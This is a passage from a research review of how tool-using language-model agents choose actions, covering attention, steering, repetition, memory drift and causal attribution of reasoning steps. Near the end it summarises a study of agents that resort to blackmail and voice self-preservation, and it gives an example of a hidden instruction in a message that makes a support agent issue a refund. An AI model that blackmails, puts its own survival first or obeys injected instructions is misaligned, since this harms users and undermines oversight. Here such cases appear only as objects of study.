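Chen also built a selector that doesn't use the correct answer. When the model's two most probable tool names are close in probability, the selector picks, from the top three, the one whose definition received the most attention before the call. This raised accuracy from 78.0 to 89.9 percent on BFCL and from 75.9 to 90.7 percent on Seal-Tools, a second benchmark. Attention thus contains usable information about which tool is right. But without the selector, the same models named the right tool in about 93 percent of the calls they wrote themselves on BFCL and 92 percent on Seal-Tools. When Chen added the selector's pick to the prompt as a hint, the share of fully correct BFCL calls rose from 57.2 to 59.0 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

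Chen's only multi-step test used scripted airline customer-service tasks of three or four steps. After each step, the script continued with the correct call, whatever the model had chosen. The attention bias still controlled the choice, raising the average probability of the right tool from 0.06 to 0.85 across its range, but the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points. In the two models that made enough errors to compare, the margin before the call predicted errors with scores of only 0.48 and 0.73. In a real run, the context would also contain the model's own mistakes and perhaps stored memories, which could distort its choice of tool.

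### Reading tool choice from hidden states

Chen presents the attention results as a second view of a readout bottleneck, in which a model identifies the right tool internally but fails to pick it. Chen treats studies of hidden states as having already established this bottleneck. Those studies show that a model's hidden states contain information about its tool choice, and that changing those states can change the choice, but they give much less support to the bottleneck itself.

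In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each tool by averaging the residual stream at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They then steered models from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two tools' vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this produced a call to the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of 210 tool pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

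Such a vector might only make the target's name more likely, as Chen's output bias does. Wu and colleagues checked this by removing the part of the vector that directly raises or lowers the scores of the tools' names. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs still switched.

| Model | Middle layer, full vector | Middle layer, name part removed | Last layer, full vector | Last layer, name part removed |
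|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

Steering at the last layer works like an output bias. In the middle layers, it changes a stage of the decision before the final readout, and errors could arise at that stage too.

A readout bottleneck would also require the hidden state to contain a better answer than the one the model gives, and Wu and colleagues found signs of the opposite. On BFCL, the instruction-tuned models wrote the right tool more often than the researchers could identify it by matching the hidden state to the nearest tool vector. When the researchers replaced the tool in the least certain calls with the one indicated by the hidden state, accuracy fell in every model. A separate text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did. The right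 tool may therefore be readable from the hidden state because the request makes it obvious, even if the model hasn't chosen it.

Hidden states can also help to detect wrong calls, but the evidence is weaker than the overall scores suggest. The difference in similarity between the two nearest tool vectors predicted errors with a score of 0.74 to 0.79. Most of that predictive power came from differences between the lists of tools, and within comparable lists the score was only 0.51 to 0.63. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that detected wrong calls with 73 to 86 percent accuracy. Running the model several times and comparing its calls was about 94 percent accurate but took more computation. Like any probe, these classifiers don't show where the errors arise.

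### Deciding whether to call a tool

The evidence for a readout failure is better for a different decision, whether to call a tool at all. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on the middle layers of small Qwen models could almost perfectly separate requests that needed a tool from those that didn't. Yet the models made no call in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed one. Adding or subtracting a steering vector when the probe was confident raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut its rate of unnecessary calls from 15 to 5 percent. The probe may again have relied on obvious features of the requests, but here the information was clearly available and the model often didn't act on it.

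The condition on the probe's confidence matters. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that steering on every request reduces calls to tools that don't exist but makes the model less capable. Steering only when a detector finds a problem reduces those calls and makes the model more capable. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, also read the need for a tool from internal features, but removed those features only from their probe's input. They point out that this tests what the probe relies on, not what the model does.

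In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) examined both attention and hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, changing one verb in a coding request, for example from "write" to "discuss", switched the model from a tool call to a text reply. Adding a single vector at layer 24 made the model call a tool every time on requests of the "discuss" type. In later layers, three heads attended more to the template for formatting calls when the model was about to make one. In a heat map, these heads would appear to trigger the call.

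Gong and colleagues then patched individual heads from runs that led to a tool call into matching runs that led to a text reply. A head's direct support is the difference between the two runs in how much the head itself adds to the score of the token that opens a tool call.

| Head | Among the three with the attention shift | Direct support for a call | Replies switched to calls |
|---|---|---|---|
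| Layer 33, head 29 | yes | 7.91 | 4.9% |
| Layer 29, head 9 | yes | 4.15 | 17.8% |
| Layer 33, head 11 | yes | 3.32 | 0% |
| Layer 28, head 3 | no | 0.26 | 32.5% |
| Layer 25, head 6 | no | 0.06 | 36.9% |

The two heads that switched the most replies contribute almost nothing directly to the call token and instead act through later parts of the model. The three heads with the conspicuous attention shift mostly respond to a decision already under way. When Gong and colleagues added the layer-24 vector to a request for discussion, these three heads supported a call almost as strongly as they did when the user had asked for code.

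## Agents that copy their earlier turns

An agent in a real run reads its own earlier mistakes, unlike the model in Chen's scripted test, and it often repeats an action long after the action has stopped working. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this tendency conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They studied it in eight environments, including a maze, a simulated household, an online shop and several puzzle games, and linked it to a distinctive pattern in the attention weights.

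### Diagonal attention

Suppose a coding agent wrote "I will open dates.py next" a few turns ago and is now writing "I will open tests.py next". As it writes each word, the model may attend to the matching place in the old reply. A heat map of this attention, with the new reply down the side and the old one along the top, would then show a bright diagonal line. Wan and colleagues found such lines between an agent's current reply and its earlier ones, even when the replies differed.

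To measure the pattern, they added up the weight that each new token gives to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σᵣ Σⱼ aᵢ(r, j), for |j − i| ≤ 5

Here n is the number of tokens in the current reply, and aᵢ(r, j) is the attention weight from token i of that reply to token j of earlier reply r. The weights come from the model's final layer and are averaged over all heads. Wan and colleagues report that other layers showed a similar trend.

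The band covers up to 11 tokens of each earlier reply. If a reply has 40 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over them, about a quarter of that attention still counts as diagonal. Changes in D are therefore more informative than its size.

As the history grew, attention to the agent's earlier replies rose steadily and attention to the standing instructions fell. Attention to the user's side of the conversation, which contains the results of the agent's actions, stayed roughly stable. Those results accumulate at the same rate as the replies, so having more text to attend to doesn't alone explain the rise.

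Diagonal attention could cause repetition or be a by-product of it. Many models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. When a new reply begins like an old one, these heads attend to successive tokens of the old reply as the model generates the new one. They may be copying the old reply, but they would show much the same pattern if something else caused the repetition. Wan and colleagues say they have not established a cause.

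### Clearing the history

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of managing an agent's history. A round is one message to the agent and its reply. The table shows average scores over the eight environments.

| What the agent can read | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds, up to a limit for each task | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| The latest 6 rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
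| Summaries and recent rounds | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Recent rounds, periodically cleared | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

In the last method, the harness lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest one. The summary method clears the history on the same schedule but adds a summary of what it deletes. For Qwen3-8B, the summaries made no difference on average, and Wan and colleagues infer that summarising helps mainly because it clears the history.

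The gain from clearing was largest in the maze, where Qwen3-8B scored 83.0 with clearing and 39.0 with its full history. Other tasks depend more on the history. In a web research test, a different model scored 25.0 with everything cleared, the same as with a window of six rounds, and 29.3 with all but the latest six rounds cleared.

Clearing lowered diagonal attention by 7 percent, so attention and scores both moved in the directions that Wan and colleagues expected. But clearing is a poor test of diagonal attention because it makes many other changes, any of which could improve the score. Deleting a round has the same effect as masking it in every head and layer. The agent loses its old replies, the results of its actions, any false conclusions it drew from them, and any bad examples it might imitate through a mechanism other than diagonal attention. The context also becomes shorter, which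 leaves more attention weight for the instructions and the latest result.

Qwen3-8B scored 4 points higher with a history that grows from 1 round to 11 between clearings than with a fixed window of six rounds. The growing history also averages six rounds, so average length doesn't explain its advantage.

Another maze experiment varied the content of the agent's initial history while keeping its length fixed. The agent always started from the same position, but its history contained either four sensible moves (left, left, up, up) or a loop (right, left, right, left). Agents did much worse after the loop. With a six-round window they scored only 3.1, although the loop soon dropped out of the window. The agent's own later moves had replaced it and could keep the pattern going. With periodic clearing, the score was 32.8. The experiment is good evidence that agents imitate their history, regardless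 of which attention heads are responsible.

### Training against imitation

Wan and colleagues also trained models to imitate less. At each sampled step, they had the model propose one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the latest six rounds. They kept the cases where the two differed and trained the model to prefer the short-history action, on the assumption that it contained less imitation. The method needs no information about which action was better. For a pair of actions, the training minimises

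L = −log σ(β [log(π(s)/π₀(s)) − log(π(f)/π₀(f))])

where s is the short-history action, f is the full-history action, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained and original models, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from f to s. Both probabilities are calculated from the short history, so the model never practises on the long one.

The training used 1,000 pairs per environment and changed about 0.4 percent of the parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

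| History | Score before | Score after | Change in diagonal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 59.0 | −14.5% |
| Latest 6 rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | −11% |
| Periodically cleared | 68.9 | 72.5 | −11% |

Diagonal attention fell by about 10 percent more than attention to earlier replies in general. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the training affected the copying pattern in particular, rather than just reducing the model's attention to its history.

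This is stronger evidence than the clearing experiment, because the text stays in place. But the training changed the model's behaviour, and that may have changed its attention. When a model repeats itself less, its induction heads have fewer matches to follow, so diagonal attention would fall even if it had never caused any repetition.

The scores also suggest that diagonal attention is only part of the problem. Wan and colleagues report that training reduced inertia with the full history to a level comparable to that with shorter histories. Yet the trained model scored 59.0 with its full history, below the 64.9 that the untrained model reached with a six-round window. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same training changed each of the four average scores by at most 0.6 points.

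### Blocking the diagonal and keeping the text

A direct test would leave the history unchanged and block only the diagonal, meaning the attention from each new token to the matching places in earlier replies. Researchers could save runs in which an agent is about to repeat a failed action, then let the model write its next reply with the diagonal masked. For comparison, they would mask attention of equal total weight to other places in the same replies. If diagonal attention causes the repetition, masking the diagonal should reduce it and the comparison mask should not. Adding an attention bias toward the diagonal in a run that is going well should also make the agent start to repeat itself.

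The mask would probably work best in selected heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* describes a standard way to find induction heads, which *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) applies by giving the model a list of N = 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is

I = 1/(N − 1) Σᵢ a(i, i − N + 1)

where i runs over the second copy, except its last token. This is the average weight from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time.

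Switching such heads off entirely is risky. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating more than three of them in Llama-3.1-8B effectively stopped the model from detecting patterns in its examples, but also easily broke the model. An agent may need the same heads to copy a file name or the format of a valid tool call. An agent without them might stop repeating itself only because it could no longer act, so the test would have to measure task success as well as repetition.

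Two experiments come close to this design. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied entrainment, the influence of text in the context on what a model writes next. Masking 2 to 4 percent of attention heads, while leaving the text in place, reduced the average strength of this influence from 2.02 to 1.11. Masking the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Masking the targeted heads also raised accuracy in the presence of distracting text by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models. Without distracting text, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, so these heads also serve some other purpose. The experiment did not involve agent runs.

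The other experiment, in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), did use agents. Their prompts contained records of earlier runs, which normally improve performance. Masking the ten heads with the highest retrieval scores in Qwen2.5-7B, or the top five in Llama-3.1-8B, removed much of this benefit even though the records were still in the prompt. Masking random heads had little effect. A few heads can therefore account for much of the influence that past runs have on an agent. But this influence was helpful, and the experiment masked whole heads, so the result doesn't show whether harmful repetition depends on the diagonal pattern.

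### Irrelevant memories in a tool call

Agents can also carry over too much from stored notes about the user. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether facts about a person's private life affect an agent's tool calls for work tasks. In one scenario, the memory records that the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should set the tool's `validation_mode` to "comprehensive", but the memory may lead it to choose "quick".

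Dabas and colleagues counted how many critical parameters changed for the worse compared with a run without memories. They subtracted the same rate for neutral memories to obtain the drift:

Δ = r(biased) − r(neutral)

In eight models, biased memories degraded 38 to 83 percent of the critical parameters, while neutral memories degraded 5 to 12 percent. An automated process had revised the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often drift happens in practice.

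The researchers wrote the tool call themselves up to the critical parameter, so that the next token would determine its value. They then measured Llama-3.3-70B's attention weights at that point, averaged over all heads in the upper half of the layers. With biased memories, attention shifted toward the memories and away from the request, the tool's description and the unfinished call. Some also shifted to formatting tokens that contain no information about the task. In one late layer, memories that shared words with the parameter or its degraded value received much more attention than other biased memories.

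Shared words explain only part of the drift, possibly by drawing attention to the memory, which then tips the choice. When the researchers replaced the shared words with synonyms, drift fell from 0.331 to 0.237, so about 70 percent of it remained. Someone who saw those words highlighted on a heat map and concluded that they explained the error would be mostly wrong. The test changes the text and not the attention weights, so it can't show how much of the remaining drift depends on attention to the memories' meaning.

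Dabas and colleagues had more success with the residual stream. They calculated a steering vector for each kind of bias by comparing the model's internal state when it was instructed to show the bias with its state when it was instructed to show the opposite. Biased memories moved the internal state in the same direction as instructions to show the bias. Steering the other way restored the correct value in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted, without changing the memories. Like Chen's repairs of tool choice, this shows that the direction can control the decision. Because biased memories also move the internal state in that direction, it is more likely that the error arises this way.

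These were single calls, so the experiment doesn't show how drift develops over a long run.

### How far back agents look

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) measured attention in three models during long web searches and found that agents attended more to their own past reasoning (53.7 percent of the weight at each step) than to tool results (25.6 percent). Most of the attention to results went to the latest ones, while attention to reasoning was spread more widely and rose again for the oldest turns.

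This fits the finding that removing old tool results often leaves accuracy intact. The models that attended more to reasoning from the middle of the run, and less to the latest result, also gained more from the removal, but the pattern is weak because it rests on only three models. Low attention to an old web page also doesn't mean that its content has no influence, since the agent may have restated it in its reasoning.

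Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, asked whether agents that look further back make better use of long runs. They compared Qwen3-235B, which uses standard attention in every layer, with Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model that uses it only in every fourth layer. They reconstructed equivalent attention weights for the hybrid's other layers, which are recurrent. They sampled 25 runs per type of task, picked out sentences where the agent reasoned about what to do, and found the 128 earlier tokens that each head attended to most.

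In Qwen3-235B, most heads attended to tokens far back in the context. Heads in Qwen3-Next's recurrent layers attended less far back and tended to attend to the same tokens as one another. Li and colleagues connect this to Qwen3-Next's smaller gains from longer runs. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved at increasing context budgets.

| Task and model | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
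|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Qwen3-235B | 5.1% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Search, Qwen3-Next | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Coding, Qwen3-235B | 13.9% | 27.7% | 18.4% |
| Coding, Qwen3-Next | 8.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Qwen3-235B gained more from extra context, but on search it started much lower and stayed behind the other model. On coding it lost much of its gain when the budget grew from 96,000 to 128,000 tokens. Attending further back therefore doesn't guarantee better results or prevent performance from dropping when the history grows too long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in size and training data. Because of these differences, and because the comparison involved no intervention on attention, it can't show whether the reach of attention contributes to the difference in results at all.

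### Steering agents toward relevant messages

If an agent attends to the wrong parts of its history, one remedy is to point it to better ones. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, tried this in systems where several agents solve a problem by exchanging messages. Their method, Agent-Radar, keeps the whole conversation and scores every sentence in it:

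score = λₛ^(d − 1) × λₜ^g × similarity to the current query

Here d is the number of links between the sender and the current agent, g is the age of the message in rounds, and both λs are below 1, so sentences from distant agents or early rounds must be more similar to the query to pass the threshold. The method then steers the model toward the sentences that pass.

With Qwen3-4B, Agent-Radar scored 2.0 to 7.6 points higher on all five benchmarks than a method that removes redundant agents. Comparing Agent-Radar with other versions of itself is more informative.

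| Version | MuSiQue (linked facts) | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences repeated in the prompt, no steering | 35.3 | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Steering, with distance between agents ignored | 28.4 | 84.4 | 66.2 |
| Full method | 39.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 |

Steering helped more than repeating the same sentences, but on MuSiQue, steering with a poorer choice of sentences gave worse results than no steering. Despite the paper's title, the default version adjusts the model's output scores for possible next tokens to emphasise the selected text, and doesn't change attention weights. The table shows that giving the right messages more influence can help, but not that the agents had attended to them too little.

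Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that does change the attention weights, in selected heads of an older Llama model. Scores rose from 10.4 to 15.3 on MuSiQue, from 25.6 to 28.2 on MATH-500 and from 12.4 to 15.2 on MMLU-Pro. This is direct evidence that redirecting attention can help an agent use its conversation history. But the model was very weak on these tasks. Guessing would score about 10 on MMLU-Pro, since most of its questions have ten options. A stronger model might gain less, or might already attend to the right messages.

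### Attention inferred from behaviour

Some claims about attention in agents are made without measuring it. Shehata and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Attention Stability Boundary*, describe an "Attention Latch", in which the early part of a conversation dominates a model's attention so strongly that the agent ignores a later change of plan. They tested commercial models from four families through public APIs and report no attention weights. They used another model to judge whether each answer followed the user's updated request, and inferred from the failures what the tested models had attended to.

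The formal definition of a latch concerns behaviour. A latch occurs when the agent's output carries more information about the original goal than about the update. That could happen because attention stayed on the old goal or because the model read the update but didn't act on it.

In the hardest test, the agent had to connect three facts scattered through 10,000 tokens of system logs, which also contained misleading instructions that fitted the old request. GPT-5.4 followed the update in 0.1 percent of 1,000 conversations, but succeeded every time when it could criticise and correct its first answer within the same context. Shehata and Li conclude that attention caused the first failure, since the model could evidently reason through the problem. But the second attempt would also succeed if attention had found the update the first time and a later stage had lost it. Their review of 50 failed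 conversations suggests this explanation, because in every one the model had located the update but did not carry it out. The misses on the N-back task looked similar when Gong measured the attention heads.

They also fit a U-shaped curve to the success rates, low for information in the middle of the context and high near its ends, and treat it as a profile of attention. The data don't consistently have that shape. The GPT and Claude models did better when the key information was in the middle (94.2 and 53.8 percent) than near the end (70.9 and 42.2 percent), although the two tests also differed in length and wording. The failures are a problem for anyone who wants an agent to accept a change of plan. To attribute them to attention, researchers would need to use a model whose attention weights they can read and check whether masking the old request makes the agent follow the new one.

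## Which earlier steps shaped a later one

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each sentence may depend on any earlier one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that influence the rest of a reasoning trace. They measured attention and also intervened in two ways on the same traces, so their data can show whether the sentences that receive the most attention matter most.

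### One trace, three measures

The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

One problem is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would make 20 for five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The table summarises the model's correct trace.

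| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | The model decides to check this, since a leading zero might matter |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal and work out the bits from there |
| 32 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 41 | That value needs 19 bits |
| 44 | The two answers disagree |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros don't count |

Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. Some heads, which they called receiver heads, concentrate this attention on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the 16 to 64 heads with the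 highest kurtosis, depending on the analysis, out of the model's 1,920.

The masking measure blocks attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, but leaves the text unchanged. The model then processes the rest of the trace again, and the researchers measure how much its predictions change for the tokens of each later sentence.

Resampling changes the text itself. The model continues the trace 100 times from just before a sentence S and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, the researchers keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, according to a separate model that compares sentences. The importance of S is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

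importance(S) = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

The KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. If the model were right 80 percent of the time with S and 30 percent without it, and its wrong answers were all the same, the importance would be 0.58. Resampling can also measure the effect of S on a later sentence by comparing how often a sentence with that meaning appears with and without S.

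In the example, resampling singles out sentence 13, where the model's chance of reaching the right answer jumps after declining from sentence 6 to sentence 12. When the model instead began to write the first digit as 0110, it ended with the wrong answer. Masking links the doubt in sentence 12 to the conflict it leads to and to the explanation in sentence 66. Receiver heads attend most to sentences that start a calculation or state an important result.

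### How far the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the measures within each trace, using rank correlations. These comparisons concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
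| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

The correlation between attention and resampling is consistent but weak. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means that the two measures rank a pair of sentences in the same order about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For a correlation of 0.34, the figure is about 62 percent. Receiver heads therefore give some information about which sentences tend to matter, but very little about whether a particular sentence did.

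The measures could disagree even if each worked perfectly, because they capture different effects. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including what changes when the model takes a different path. Without sentence 13, the model may never convert the number to decimal, so it may never find the conflict in sentence 44. When the researchers mask sentence 13, the conversion is still in the text, and the model can use it to find the conflict. Masking therefore measures something closer to a direct effect, although it also changes the internal vectors of the sentences in between. This probably explains why masking and resampling agree better for nearby sentences, which have fewer indirect routes between them.

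Noise also lowers the correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations each measure would have with a repeat of itself. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.22. Resampling is especially noisy when few of the 100 continuations begin with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that masking a sentence produces a trace unlike anything the model normally processes, so some of the change in its predictions may come from the gap itself.

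A sentence's receiver-head score also depends on its position. A later sentence shares attention with more earlier ones, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest neighbours.

Sentences in which the model plans or expresses doubt score high on both receiver-head attention and resampled importance. Sentences in which it checks its work also receive a lot of attention from receiver heads, but their resampled importance is low, since the final answer would usually have been the same without them. This mismatch seems too systematic to be noise, and a heat map of attention would hide it by making the checks look decisive.

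### Switching off receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter for reasoning by ablating them and having the model attempt 32 problems 16 times each. For comparison, they ablated the same number of other heads in the same layers. The unmodified model was right 64.1 percent of the time.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
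|---|---|---|
| 128 | no significant change | no significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads is statistically significant, so receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others. But 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads. The result at 128 heads is more relevant to the attention measure, because those 128 include every head that produced the sentence scores. The model did about as well without them, although the experiment could have missed a drop of a few points. By contrast, researchers broke simple lookups by masking only about 5 percent of heads, all of them retrieval heads.

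Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads. As with any ablation, even a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the drop came from losing the heads' attention to particular sentences.

### Later tests of reasoning steps

The correlations appear to rest on these 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues repeated some of their work on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not the masking analysis. They found that planning and doubt again had high resampled importance, and that receiver heads favoured the same types of sentences. Receiver heads in the Qwen model focused more sharply than those in the version without reasoning training, but Llama didn't show this difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to label thought anchors. Such heads therefore occur in several models, but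 labelling sentences by attention doesn't test whether they are important.

The main criticism of masking comes from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time from the text and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes. They tested how well each method's rankings predict the effects of perturbing the trace. On grade-school maths problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15 to 30 percent better than masking, depending on the model. The test may favour AttriCoT because it also learns its rankings from perturbations.

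Resampling has also needed revision, because a model often restates an idea later if it is removed only once. Two of the same lead researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace before measuring the effect on the outcome (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Branches*). They applied this to four models in a scenario where an agent may resort to blackmail. The original measure gave all types of sentences similar importance. The revised measure gave planning sentences more importance, while statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes first, had almost no effect, though a reader of the trace might easily have taken them for the motive.

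Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into the same traces. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. Similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Artificial edits can therefore make a step seem less important than it is.

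*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) partly conflicts with *Thought Anchors* on which steps matter. Du and colleagues resampled small Qwen3 models 50 times at each step and looked for lasting changes in the probability of the final answer. Consequential steps were fairly rare. In correct answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode, they were most often expressions of doubt, which also mattered in *Thought Anchors*, and calculations, which had low importance there. The two studies used different models, and Du and colleagues used a simpler measure that didn't require the replacement step to have a different meaning.

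Their results also show that the text of a step reveals little about its effect on the answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this didn't change its chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second time it raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. On easy problems, many traces contained no consequential step, because the model would almost always have reached the same answer. To avoid such problems, Bogdan and colleagues chose ones that the model solved only some of the time.

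### Tracing an agent's action

In an agent run, the possible causes of an action include instructions, stored memories, tool results and earlier actions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the model the run one component at a time and measure how probable the final action is after each. The gain from component i is

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

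In one run, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest increase in the probability of that recommendation came from an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The researchers then scored each sentence in that message by how much the probability fell without it and by how well the sentence on its own supported the recommendation.

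Across eight runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 94 percent of the top-ranked sentences were ones human annotators had also marked, compared with 81 percent when sentences were ranked by removal alone. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the difference is two of 16 passages. Qian and colleagues mention attention as another way to score sentences but didn't test it.

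In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (August 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using a benchmark of 1,351 agent runs. Each run is labelled with the component that was the main cause of an action or refusal. They tested one method that adds components in order, as Qian and colleagues do, and another that removes each component from the full history. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

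| What the agent did | Adding components | Removing components |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |
| All runs | 37% | 54% |

Removal identified the cause in 92 percent of runs when the cause came immediately before the action. When the cause was further back, both methods found it only about 30 percent of the time. On ordinary tasks, removal found distant causes in 12 percent of runs. A likely reason is that the agent's later steps repeat the user's request, so the action remains probable even when the original request is removed. Adding components in order counts the request's effect when the request first appears.

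The labels, which a language model helped to produce, are not measured causes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other plausible explanations. A single label may also be too simple. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The agent chose to cancel because of the airline's policy, but it got the reservation number from the user's first message.

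Liu and colleagues therefore include the auditor's question in their method. They use a small open model to read the run and compare the actual action with an alternative that omits the aspect in question. They calculate how sensitive the model's preference for the actual action is to each part of the history, then combine this gradient with a measure of that part's similarity to the question. With Granite 3.3-2B as the small model, the method ranked the right source first for 57 percent of questions, compared with 32 percent for removal. With Qwen3.5-2B, removal did better, at 45 percent against 38 percent, even though it didn't use the question.

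The main comparisons in these three studies don't include attention weights, so they don't show whether attention would do better or worse than removal on whole agent runs.

### Resampling a step of a run

All of these methods keep the recorded action fixed and measure how well the history predicts it. Other methods rerun the agent. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes corrections to one step of a failed run, and the agent reruns from there. The step counts as responsible if any correction leads to success. This helps find a repair, but a late correction might rescue a run that went wrong earlier. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method for groups of agents. The method keeps the conversation up to a decision and samples other messages that one agent could have sent.

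Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, resamples a step from the same model instead of correcting it. For example, a support agent might read a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decide to comply, call the refund tool and write a polite confirmation. The tool call carries out the harm, but the agent decided to comply in an earlier step. Resampling that decision repeatedly shows how often the agent would have acted differently.

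Resampling an early step gives every later step a new chance to go differently, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the agent makes the real decision again afterwards. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose resampling still clearly changes the outcome. When a failure requires two mistakes together, Shah divides the responsibility by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of fixed and resampled steps. In a synthetic test, this method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two equally responsible steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one.

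*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, September 2026) argues that researchers should resample steps rather than delete them, because an agent wouldn't normally encounter a run with a missing step. This matches what Macar and colleagues found about artificial edits. But Mahale also uses an artificial four-step run to show that resampling can mislead. The first three steps are coin flips with values 0 or 1, and only the second of these, a retrieval, affects the outcome. The fourth step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call values, and it was 1 in the recorded run.

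| Resampled step | Change in outcome, later steps sampled afresh | Change in outcome, later steps reuse the original random draws |
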